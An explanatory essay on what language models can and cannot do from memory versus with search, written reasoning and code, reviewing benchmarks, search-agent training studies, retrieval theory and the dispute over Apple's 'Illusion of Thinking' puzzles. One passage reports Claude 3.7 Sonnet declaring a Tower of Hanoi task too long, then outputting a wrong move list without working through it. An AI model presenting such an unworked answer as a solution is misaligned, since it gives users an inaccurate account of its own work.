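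Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a search tool helps a model reverse a fact that it saw in only one order during training. *LiveBrowseComp* comes closest because many of its questions describe something and ask for its name, whereas web pages usually start from the name. Its questions also require several steps, so the scores don't measure reversal alone. Even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse a sentence in its prompt, so the difficulty is much more likely to be finding the right page than reading the name off it.

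The 97% for Gemini 3 Pro also doesn't measure how well it searches. On questions that need two papers, it opened both 75.2% of the time. Other models were worse at using what they had read. MiniMax M2.7 answered 63.6% of one-paper questions correctly after reading the paper, but only 46.5% of two-paper questions after reading both, where guessing would give 25%. Having the facts in the prompt and room to write steps doesn't guarantee a right answer.

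### The same model with and without search

Several recent benchmarks score memory and search separately. *LiveBrowseComp* has the most useful results. It first measured how much models could do without tools on older tests, including BrowseComp, a 2025 set of 1,266 questions that need long web research, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. With tools, the models could search the web, read pages and run Python code.

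| Model | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | BrowseComp | 44.5% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | BrowseComp | 20.4% | 69.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | Humanity's Last Exam | 50.2% | 58.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | *LiveBrowseComp* | under 2% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *LiveBrowseComp* | under 2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | *LiveBrowseComp* | under 2% | 43.2% |

In the first three rows, a question counts as solved if any of four attempts was right. The scores with tools in the last three rows are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than they would be under that rule. The models could probably write out their reasoning in both columns, in which case the difference between the columns is what tools add beyond chain of thought.

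MiniMax M2.5 could answer nearly half of the BrowseComp questions before searching, so its 73% with tools is weaker evidence of what search contributes than it seems. Tracing the content of agents' queries also showed that, for every model, more than half of the queries came from something in the model's own reasoning instead of from a search result. When a question gives clues and asks for a name, such an agent may think of a candidate and then search to check it. It then goes from the name to the facts, which is the direction its training favors. The multiple-choice results on reversal suggested much the same strategy, except that there the test supplied the candidates.

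For this reason, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts published in the previous 90 days. Models scored close to zero on them from memory. People who could use only web search solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new set is probably not much harder to research. With search, most models still scored 25 to 40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. Some of that drop is probably because models could no longer recall the answers, although the new questions may also be harder for models in ways that don't affect people.

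*REDSearcher* (2026), which introduces a search agent, argues that the gain from tools measures search skill better than the final score does. This favors its own agent, which had the lowest score without tools of the systems compared, but the table gives the argument some support. MiniMax M2.5 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on BrowseComp with tools, but DeepSeek gained more from them (49.4 points against 28.5) and scored ten points higher on the new questions.

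The raw gain favors models that start with low scores, because they have more questions left to get right. A fairer measure is the gain as a share of the questions the model missed without tools. That share is 51% for MiniMax (28.5 of 55.5 points) and 62% for DeepSeek (49.4 of 79.6 points), so DeepSeek still improves more. Two models are too few to settle how best to measure search skill.

The gain from search is much smaller on easy questions. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compared answers from memory with answers from a search system on six older sets of questions. On the sets that need only one fact, accuracy from memory soon caught up with the search system's as the models made more attempts. The comparison favors memory because it sets several attempts without search against one attempt with it, but the result still suggests that the models had stored many of the answers. Asking a model to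 reason more makes little difference on such questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that already reasons by default, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions.

For rarer facts, supplying the text makes a large difference. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) tried to teach models facts more thoroughly through training, and compared them with models that had the correct document in the prompt. The models with the document still did substantially better. The paper also cites published reports that models using good retrieval systems score nearly as high as models given the correct document. If so, most of the benefit of search on questions about single facts comes from the text itself.

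The number of searches a model makes is a poor guide to how much it depends on them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores memory and search separately and gives every model the same search engine. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest search score but made fewer searches on average than other top models. It may write better queries, or it may already know more of the answers and have less to look up. We can't tell which from the search score alone.

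### How errors add up over several look-ups

Turning a chain into single look-ups makes each step easier, but the agent still has to get every step right. Suppose it gets each look-up right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Then it answers a two-hop question correctly with probability $0.95^2$, or about 90%, and a five-hop question with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%.

Retries change this a great deal. If the agent notices every failed look-up and tries again once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The chance of getting all five steps right is then

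$$(1 - 0.05^2)^5 \approx 0.988$$

or about 99%. The improvement depends on noticing the failures. If the agent notices only half of them, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 0.974$, and the chance of getting all five right is about 88%.

| | Two hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 90% | 77% |
| One retry, half of the failures noticed | 95% | 88% |
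| One retry, every failure noticed | 99.5% | 99% |

An agent has a reasonable chance of noticing a failed look-up, because the result is in the text. If a search for "Hay birthplace" returns pages about farming, the model can read them in the next forward pass and write a better query. A model that has to answer at once cannot go back in this way. If an early layer produces the wrong spouse, the pass continues to the end, and the error may be visible only in the answer.

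The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt. The page may not exist, or the model may misunderstand the question in the same way twice. If the agent notices every failure but only half of its retries succeed, its score on five hops is again about 88%.

Park and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the multiplication. When a question needed one paper, Gemini 3 Pro opened it 86.8% of the time. If finding one paper doesn't affect the chance of finding another, it should find both papers $0.868^2$, or 75.3%, of the time when a question needs two. The measured rate was 75.2%. The same calculation came within four percentage points of the measured rate for all six commercial models tested. These rates already include any retries by the agents.

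Some weaker models did better than multiplying the chances of finding each paper would predict. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, opened the paper 62.1% of the time on questions that needed one. If finding each paper were independent, it would open both papers 39% of the time on questions that needed two, but it did so 52.1% of the time. Its failures may cluster on certain questions, so that a model that finds one paper is more likely to find the other. The one-paper and two-paper questions may also differ in other ways, since they are not versions of the same question.

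Retries also use up resources. Park and colleagues limited each run to 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points. Opening a section of a paper used five points, so an agent could open at most six sections, even if it used no points on searching. On a question that needs two papers, it could open a few wrong sections and still finish, but an agent following a five-hop chain under the same limits could open only one.

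## Which failures remain when the model can search?

A search tool can't help until the model decides to use it. The model then has to write a query that finds the right page, and rely on that page even if its own memory points to a different answer. These steps all depend on the model's trained weights, so a search agent can fail in ways that more turns would not fix. If two stored facts together imply something new, the model also won't look for the connection unless something prompts it to.

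### Searching too little and too much

A model that is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to look it up. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two search agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, failed to search when they needed to and how often they searched unnecessarily. Both agents are built on an open Qwen model with seven billion weights, and they were tested on questions that needed several look-ups. The researchers split each answer into steps. For each step with a search, they had the model answer the same sub-question using only its memory and the preceding text. By this test, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary. Among the steps without a search, 63% of R1-Searcher's and 34% of Search-R1's contained errors.

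Some of those errors are probably mistakes in reasoning, so these figures overstate how often the agents failed to search when they needed to. Even so, the same agents looked up things they already knew and guessed at things they didn't. Making them search more across the board would reduce the guessing but add unnecessary searches.

Developers usually train search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed one agent through this training. By step 50 it almost never answered without searching, and later about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. A fixed penalty on searches made the agent skip ones it needed, and training collapsed at around step 250. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists the opposite problem, in which agents rewarded only for final answers answer from memory when the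 question needs outside or current information.

A fixed penalty also doesn't adjust as the model's knowledge changes during training. In the same experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Tang and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If it often succeeded without search, every search reduced its reward. If it succeeded only with search, it lost reward only for searches beyond the fewest that had led to a right answer. Their agent, which had seven billion weights, averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, compared with 2.19 searches and 49.8% for the most accurate rival. An agent can apparently learn fairly well when to search, at least on the kind of question it trained on.

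Models that can search still sometimes answer questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised the average accuracy of nine models on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it made most of the models less likely to decline the unanswerable questions. The paper reports a relative drop of 12.8% in how often models declined these questions. More than half of that drop comes from Hermes 3, a model with three billion weights, which declined 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The drop for the other eight models averaged only about 2.5 percentage points.

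### When memory and search disagree

A model that searches at the right time may still ignore the result. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) summarises earlier work in which ChatGPT kept to a wrong stored answer more than half the time, even when given correct evidence. Another study it cites found that models accept outside evidence when their initial confidence is low, but may reject a claim that is too far from what they learned. Rejecting such claims protects a model against nonsense but does harm when its training data is out of date. Guo et al. suggest that this may explain why some models refuse to accept the current date from a tool that reports it correctly.

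In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in small open models with seven to nine billion weights. They recorded each model's answers from memory to 542 factual questions, then showed it a tool result that they had made either right or wrong. Because they knew which source was correct, they could tell useful trust from misplaced trust. The table gives the range across four models trained to follow instructions.

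| Model's own answer | Tool's answer | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer 6.5% to 17.1% of the time |
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the right answer 86.0% to 93.1% of the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer 78.4% to 86.0% of the time |

These models followed a wrong tool almost as readily as a right one, so they were hardly weighing the tool's answer against their own, though following the tool is sensible if tools are usually right. Fine-tuning on examples of both right and wrong tools helped unevenly. Llama 3.1 went from keeping its right answers 17.1% of the time to 31.6%, and still followed correct tools about 93% of the time. Mistral 7B went from 10.9% to 53.4%, but its rate of following correct tools fell from 86.0% to 57.9%. Mistral's change improves overall accuracy only if the model is right and the tool wrong at least two-thirds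 as often as the reverse, which is unlikely with a decent search engine.

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compared seven models and found less conflict between memory and tools in the larger ones. Adding retrieved text reduced the rate of conflict by 2 to 6 points in the most capable models and by 8 to 15 points in the others. However, a lower rate of conflict doesn't mean the model chose the right answer.

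Agents that read whole documents seem to trust them less than the small models trusted a tool's short reply. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked four agents after a search returned a page that supported the correct answer. The evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time. A single name returned by a tool needs little interpretation, but in a long page the model has to find the relevant sentence, possibly while pursuing another candidate answer.

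Agents that search have trouble dropping an early wrong answer. *FALCA* (2026) describes agents that keep gathering support for their first guess and rarely try to refute it, so the error enters their working notes and steers the next searches. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this kind of effect by keeping the question and documents fixed and changing only the starting conditions, such as the order of the results. Final answers depended more on the order of the early evidence when agents searched and opened documents themselves than when they received all the evidence at once. Searching can therefore introduce errors that would not occur if the facts were already in the prompt.

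### Finding the right page

An agent also has to name what it is looking for. A keyword search for "glasses" can miss a page about "spectacles". Many search systems therefore use embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, often about a thousand, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's.

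Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, showed that retrieval with embeddings can fail on very easy requests. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each query had two right profiles. These all came from a group of 46 people, and the queries covered nearly every possible pair. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles among their first 100 results, while BM25, a standard keyword method, scored nearly perfectly. The researchers then replaced the items in a 46-profile version with synonyms. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and that of one leading embedding model fell by 38.9%.

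Weller and colleagues explain the embedding failures partly by geometry. Suppose a system must be able to return any set of $k$ documents out of $n$, and must score the right documents above the wrong ones by at least $2\gamma$. Each set needs its own query vector, and these vectors have to lie some distance apart. Only so many of them fit into a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers, so

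$$d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, a system that could return any set of 1,000 documents out of a million would need at least 3,296 dimensions. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000.

This bound does not explain the failure on the profiles, because it requires only three dimensions for pairs drawn from 46 documents. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the numbers directly to fit the task, twelve dimensions were enough, while the models they tested had at least 1,024. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of dimensions that grows only with $k$ and the logarithm of $n$ is enough to separate right from wrong documents almost as well as possible. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) examines the remaining gap between what the geometry allows and what trained networks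 achieve. For requests with a few right answers, the failure is therefore more likely to come from how the networks learn than from having too few dimensions.

An agent can work around much of this by trying synonyms or reading more of the results itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when the 46 profiles were in its prompt. Reading all 50,000 profiles would have taken much more computation, so the search still has to put the right page in a short list. According to *LiveBrowseComp*, agents often only rephrase a failed query, which may help if they used the wrong word but not if they are looking for the wrong thing.

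### Knowledge that no page contains

Much of what makes an experienced worker useful was never written down, such as a sense of which supplier tends to deliver late. The podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of them. *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna, attributes the trouble to models' inability to learn. An Understanding AI newsletter article describes the missing ability as recognising new patterns and forming new hunches from information a model encounters while working. One reader added that people trust an experienced worker's hunch because the worker has made wrong calls before and faced the consequences.

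Agents can keep notes as they work, which turns some of this knowledge into text they can search later. But the notes contain only what the agent noticed and thought worth recording, and a hunch often rests on many small observations that nobody would record individually.

Other tasks leave no time for a search. A live interpreter has to produce the next sentence while the speaker is still talking, so a model in that role would have to rely mostly on what it can recall and combine immediately. Search benchmarks such as *LiveBrowseComp*, which gave agents up to 250 steps per question, are a poor guide to such work.

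### Connections nobody asked for

In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorised so much had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) records that the economist Tyler Cowen quipped in 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." By February 2025 Cowen found that less clear, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer.

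Suppose one paper reports that a compound lowers the level of a protein, and a paper in a different field reports that patients with a certain disease have too much of that protein. An agent asked whether the compound might treat the disease can search for both papers and combine them, but without that question it has no query to write. Two-hop tests don't measure this failure because their questions name the starting point and the relations to follow.

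*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggests that models lack two things. Their weights are fixed, so they cannot learn from what they have just worked out. They also compute only when prompted, whereas a person's brain keeps working in the background and occasionally produces an idea unrelated to the task at hand. Gwern proposes a loop in which software draws two facts at random from a store, prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious, and then prompts a model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good results go back into the store.

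The loop would need a lot of computation because nearly all pairs are useless. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, so a model that wrote 1,000 tokens on each would write 500 trillion tokens. Gwern's scheme needs no separate search for combinations of three facts, because a useful pair becomes a single item that the loop can pair again. Gwern guesses from the human example that this background work might cost up to twenty times as much as the tasks themselves, which few users would pay for. Pairing only related facts would take less computation, but the most valuable connections may be between distant ones.

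Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who had been trying to build something similar, reports that asking models how two ideas connect does not work very well. According to a Slashdot summary, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that AI was only filling in gaps between known facts and would need to ask unexpected questions to make breakthroughs. Others replied that an isolated success or failure proves little, because a system that suggests enough ideas will sometimes be right. On this view, the useful measure is how often models find and recognise new ideas compared with scientists.

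Models settled well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026, so Gwern's statement that they had "yet to produce a genuine breakthrough" no longer holds there. Some of their proofs took approaches that people had missed. GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that reasons at length before it answers, produced one such proof for a question in a line of work that began with a 1935 paper by Paul Erdős. Earlier work had translated the question into probability, which seemed the natural move. The model's proof stayed within analysis throughout, using the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of prime numbers.

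This is good evidence against the strong version of the argument. GPT-5.4 Pro had fixed weights and no background process, and it still applied a familiar tool to a problem where mathematicians had not used it. The result shows that a model can find an unexpected connection when a person chooses the problem and the model has room to write out its reasoning. But it is weak evidence that a model would have raised the question itself.

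Mathematics also suits this way of working because it has long lists of unsolved problems, and people or software can check the proofs. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Someone with a reliable checker can run all 300 and keep any that pass, but otherwise a person has to find about three correct answers among 300 plausible ones.

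A commenter on a Dwarkesh Podcast episode makes a related distinction, named after two nineteenth-century mathematicians. An "Abel problem" has a fast, automatic check, and the commenter thinks the leading developers have largely solved this kind. With a "Galois problem", it may take a century to see whether a new connection was worth making, and the commenter sees no progress there. Galois problems are also an objection to Gwern's loop, which assumes that judging an idea is easier than producing it. That is usually true for a pun or a proof, but a model that scores a new research direction from one to ten may favor ideas that resemble ones people already value. Laboratory science falls in between, since an experiment can test the proposed link between the compound and the disease, though far more slowly than software can check a proof.

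Cowen's quip now looks more plausible than it did in early 2025, at least for mathematics, because models found new connections when people kept asking for them. Developers can automate some of the asking by telling an agent to search recent papers for pairs that bear on each other. Both of the facts to be connected would then be in the prompt, and the remaining difficulty is choosing which pairs to examine.

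Latent reasoning could let the agent make that choice with much less computation. If reading about the protein in one paper made the model recall the other paper, the agent would not have to search billions of pairs. Liu and colleagues found that lower layers recall a broad range of related entities, which suggests that networks do some of this without a specific request. But those associations probably reflect what texts often mention together, and a discovery needs two facts that no text has yet connected.

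A direct test could adapt the invented facts that Balesni and colleagues used. Researchers could place two related facts in separate documents, give an agent another task that requires reading both, and count how often it mentions the connection. They could then ask it about the connection outright. If the agent identified the connection much more often when asked, that would mean the model can make the link but often doesn't do so unprompted.

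## Does success with tools show that the limit was never real?

Search and written reasoning fix many of the failures that show up in closed-book tests. It is tempting to conclude that the models never had a real limit and that the tests were unfair. The argument runs as follows:

1. Models fail these tests only under a restriction that their users don't face, such as a ban on looking things up, writing out steps or running code.
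2. Performance under an unnatural restriction doesn't reveal what a system is able to do.
3. So the failures don't reveal a deficit.

The first premise is mostly true of the invented facts in these experiments. It is less true of work such as live interpreting, which leaves no time for a search, or of agents that don't search because they are confident in a wrong answer.

The second premise is weaker. An optician covers a patient's left eye, a restriction the patient hardly ever faces in daily life, because two open eyes can hide a fault in one of them. If the patient reads the whole chart with both eyes and none of it with the right eye alone, the right eye is bad, however well the patient gets along in daily life. Closed-book tests similarly isolate the network and its weights by cutting off everything else, so a failure gives information about them.

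The argument also starts from the success of a system, made up of a model, a search engine and the software that connects them, and ends with a claim about the model. Logicians call this the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), for example, language models played a deduction game similar to Clue, and some had a tool that kept a table of the remaining possibilities. Groups in which only a minority of players had the table made accusations almost as accurately as groups in which everyone had it. A group's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether any one player could keep track of the possibilities unaided. GPT-4o-mini made wrong deductions at a similar rate with and without the table.

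A model's success with a tool may not come from the tool. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) studied six models that could call tools while answering questions about images. In many runs, the model called a tool and then did not use what it returned, and a minority of runs accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

### Removing a hindrance or supplying the missing part

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know of their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Someone who gets lost in a sentence with three nested clauses may know the grammar but have run out of short-term memory. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, arguing that a machine's strange failures may be superficial and that researchers need fairer comparisons before they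 infer a deep difference from people. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have since described a similar mistake in tests of language models, where testers overlook a side factor that stops a model from showing an ability it has.

This supports the second premise only when the restriction hinders an ability the model already has. A quieter exam room helps a student show what she knows, whereas an answer sheet raises her mark by supplying what she may not know. So to interpret a success with help, we have to ask what the help added.

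In the reversal case, search supplies the fact, so a right answer shows only that the model can read the sentence it found. In the two-hop case, chain of thought adds no facts, so a right answer shows that the model has stored both facts and can combine them over several passes. This rules out a general inability to reason with the facts, but the limit on a single pass remains.

Filler tokens add neither facts nor reasoning, so a higher score with them is the best evidence that a model had an ability the test didn't reveal. Adding a count to 300 nearly doubled Claude Opus 4's score on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so the model must already have been able to combine the facts in the additional questions it got right, given more positions to compute over.

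Reminders are a similar case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can answer direct questions about what another person believes but don't act on the answer in a game. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the other player's beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. Prompting the model to consider the other player first improves its play. This favors the second explanation, because the prompt adds no information about the game. The failure still matters in practice, since users may not know which reminder the model needs.

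### The student and the notebook

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened it. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is as arbitrary as testing Inga with part of her brain switched off.

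The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan takes a similar position on language models in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). He asks why a debate about general intelligence should consider only the language model, when even ordinary chatbots can access the internet and run code.

Clark and Chalmers's argument, however, depends on Otto always having the notebook at hand, routinely consulting it, and trusting what is written in it. Search agents often do not meet the last two conditions, since some guess when they should search and others fail to use a page that supports the right answer. An agent's own notes may be more like Otto's notebook than the web is, and better agents could meet the conditions more fully.

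An agent could meet them all without making the component claim false. A neurologist who examines Otto will find that his brain no longer stores new addresses, which is compatible with saying that Otto, notebook included, knows where the museum is. The neurologist can also predict from this finding that Otto will be lost if the notebook is missing or he never wrote the address down.

Closed-book exams make sense for the same reason. Medical schools test students without books even though doctors can look things up, partly because a doctor has to suspect a disease before looking it up. Whether it is fair to take away the notebook depends on what the examiner wants to find out. The best-known dispute about tools and reasoning was about this question.

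### Apple's puzzles and the faults in the test

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, failed completely once puzzles passed a certain size. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They could not run code, but the restriction was looser than in a no-CoT test because the prompt contained all the rules and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens.

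One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues then put a correct algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same number of disks.

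Several of the replies had nothing to do with tools. The clearest fault was in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat and no actor may be near another agent unless their own is present. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted models as wrong for not solving such cases. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed Lawsen's comment as a joke full of mathematical errors. Lawsen had started it as a joke and later corrected an arithmetic error, but he was right that those cases were impossible. The Apple team's revised paper keeps only cases with fewer than six pairs.

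Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable cases only, again without code. The model reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their agent. This takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, though the trouble with small, tightly constrained cases was real. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point in their defence, noting that their models already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

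Another objection was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. Lawsen estimated that each Hanoi move takes ten tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can write out a solution for at most 12 or 13 disks. Fifteen disks would take about 328,000 tokens. Apple's revised paper drops everything above 12 disks. But an eight-disk answer needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain why models failed at eight disks. Marcus made this argument in less detail in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

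Models may also give up before they reach the limit. When Chan repeated the experiment with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. This would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, which the Apple team had found surprising. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this explanation by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were at most part of the problem.

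The last of these objections is statistical. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves $n$ disks with probability

$$P(n) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculated that a model with per-move accuracy $p = 0.9999$ would solve 13 disks only 44% of the time. On this account, a small, constant error rate explains the collapse. But that explanation fits the data poorly. An eight-disk puzzle has about twice as many moves as a seven-disk one, so if the error rate were constant, the chance of solving it would be about the square of the chance at seven. By Marcus's reading of Apple's chart, Claude solved somewhat under 80% of seven-disk puzzles, which predicts roughly 60% at eight disks, but it solved almost none. Errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows, perhaps because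 the model loses track of where the disks are.

The faults in the test explain the failures on the impossible crossings and the very tall towers, but not the failure at eight disks.

### The same puzzles with code

Other replies accepted that models fail at long lists of moves but objected to asking for them. Lawsen asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy, from only a few trials. The models didn't run the programs themselves, so the test changed the form of the answer more than it involved tools.

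In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) tested four open models with several kinds of help, with five attempts at each puzzle size. Their Tower of Hanoi results separate the steps of the task unusually well.

| Help given on the Tower of Hanoi | Who carries out the moves | Solved at 7 disks (four models, 20 attempts) | Solved at 9 to 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model | 9 | None |
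| Notes carried over between several replies | The model | 5 | None |
| The model writes a program and works through it itself | The model | 8 | None |
| The model writes a program and Python runs it | Python | 20 | All |

A model that wrote a program and then had to run it itself, without a computer, did no better than an unaided model. More room to write didn't help either. The models therefore had the algorithm but lacked a reliable way of carrying it out.

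The results on the other puzzles are harder to interpret. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python solved River Crossing in four of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs. But they also write that they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make the puzzle impossible above five pairs. Either the boat was larger than they state or their checker accepted wrong answers. In Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap ends of a row, no model solved the puzzle under any condition, even with three checkers a side. That version takes 15 moves, which a short program would find by trying every sequence, so the failures could come from a fault in the test as easily as from a limit that persists with tools.

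Khan and colleagues at Pfizer compared two OpenAI models that could both run Python. Without Python, o4-mini had failed on five pairs with a boat for three, and in some cases wrote that solvable puzzles were impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved that case by searching through the possible moves. At 20 pairs with a boat for four, such a search would take too long. GPT-4o wrote out a plausible but wrong strategy and did not detect the error. o4-mini also started with a wrong strategy, but it simulated the crossings, detected the broken rules and found a strategy that worked. Since both models had the same tool, the difference came from the models. This is a single case, but it shows that tool use can provide evidence about a component after all, when researchers hold the tool fixed and change the model.

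### What Apple and Marcus answered

Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that running code wouldn't measure it because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They compared their test to a maths exam that requires students to integrate by hand. They also cited the Chinese room, a 1980 thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. Chan's question about judging the whole system raises the same disagreement, so the thought experiment can't settle it.

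The exam comparison has some merit, since a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a beginner's exercise that a model could copy without understanding it. But the algorithm that generates the moves is just as well known, so a correct list of moves wouldn't show understanding either. Integrating by hand tests understanding because the student has to choose a method. Writing out 255 moves by a known rule mainly tests accuracy, like multiplying two very long numbers on paper.

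The Apple team's further reason was that a model that can't reliably carry out steps could hardly be expected to write complex code. This is the fallacy of composition, since it infers the failure of a whole from the failure of a part. In Song's tests, all four models wrote correct programs for 13 disks, including two that couldn't solve seven without tools.

Marcus also used the exam analogy, and he welcomed the success with code as a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", the combination of neural networks with explicit rules and symbols that he has long recommended. He therefore accepts that the combined system can succeed, at least sometimes, but he objects that it doesn't do so reliably and that copying a known program helps little with a new problem.

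Marcus is less consistent about the standard that models should meet. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* he conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but answered that we invented computers to do better than people at long, tedious calculations. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Marcus avoids that bias by openly asking for more than human ability. But if the standard is what we want from a machine, there is no reason to forbid it from running code. The ban makes sense only if the aim is to find out what the network understands, and on that question people's failures at eight disks count in the models' favor.

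Chan found one piece of evidence that supports the critics. Models did much better on a small River Crossing puzzle when he described it under its usual names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when he described it in terms of actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the right answer even though its written reasoning had not reached it. This suggests that the model had memorised the solution, which is more directly relevant to whether it understands the puzzle than a ban on code is.

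The dispute continued a year later. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of older models. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but added that repeating the tests would be interesting. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks the puzzles exposed an "inference horizon", the longest run of steps that a model's training lets it follow. He thinks newer models have extended it, though unevenly.

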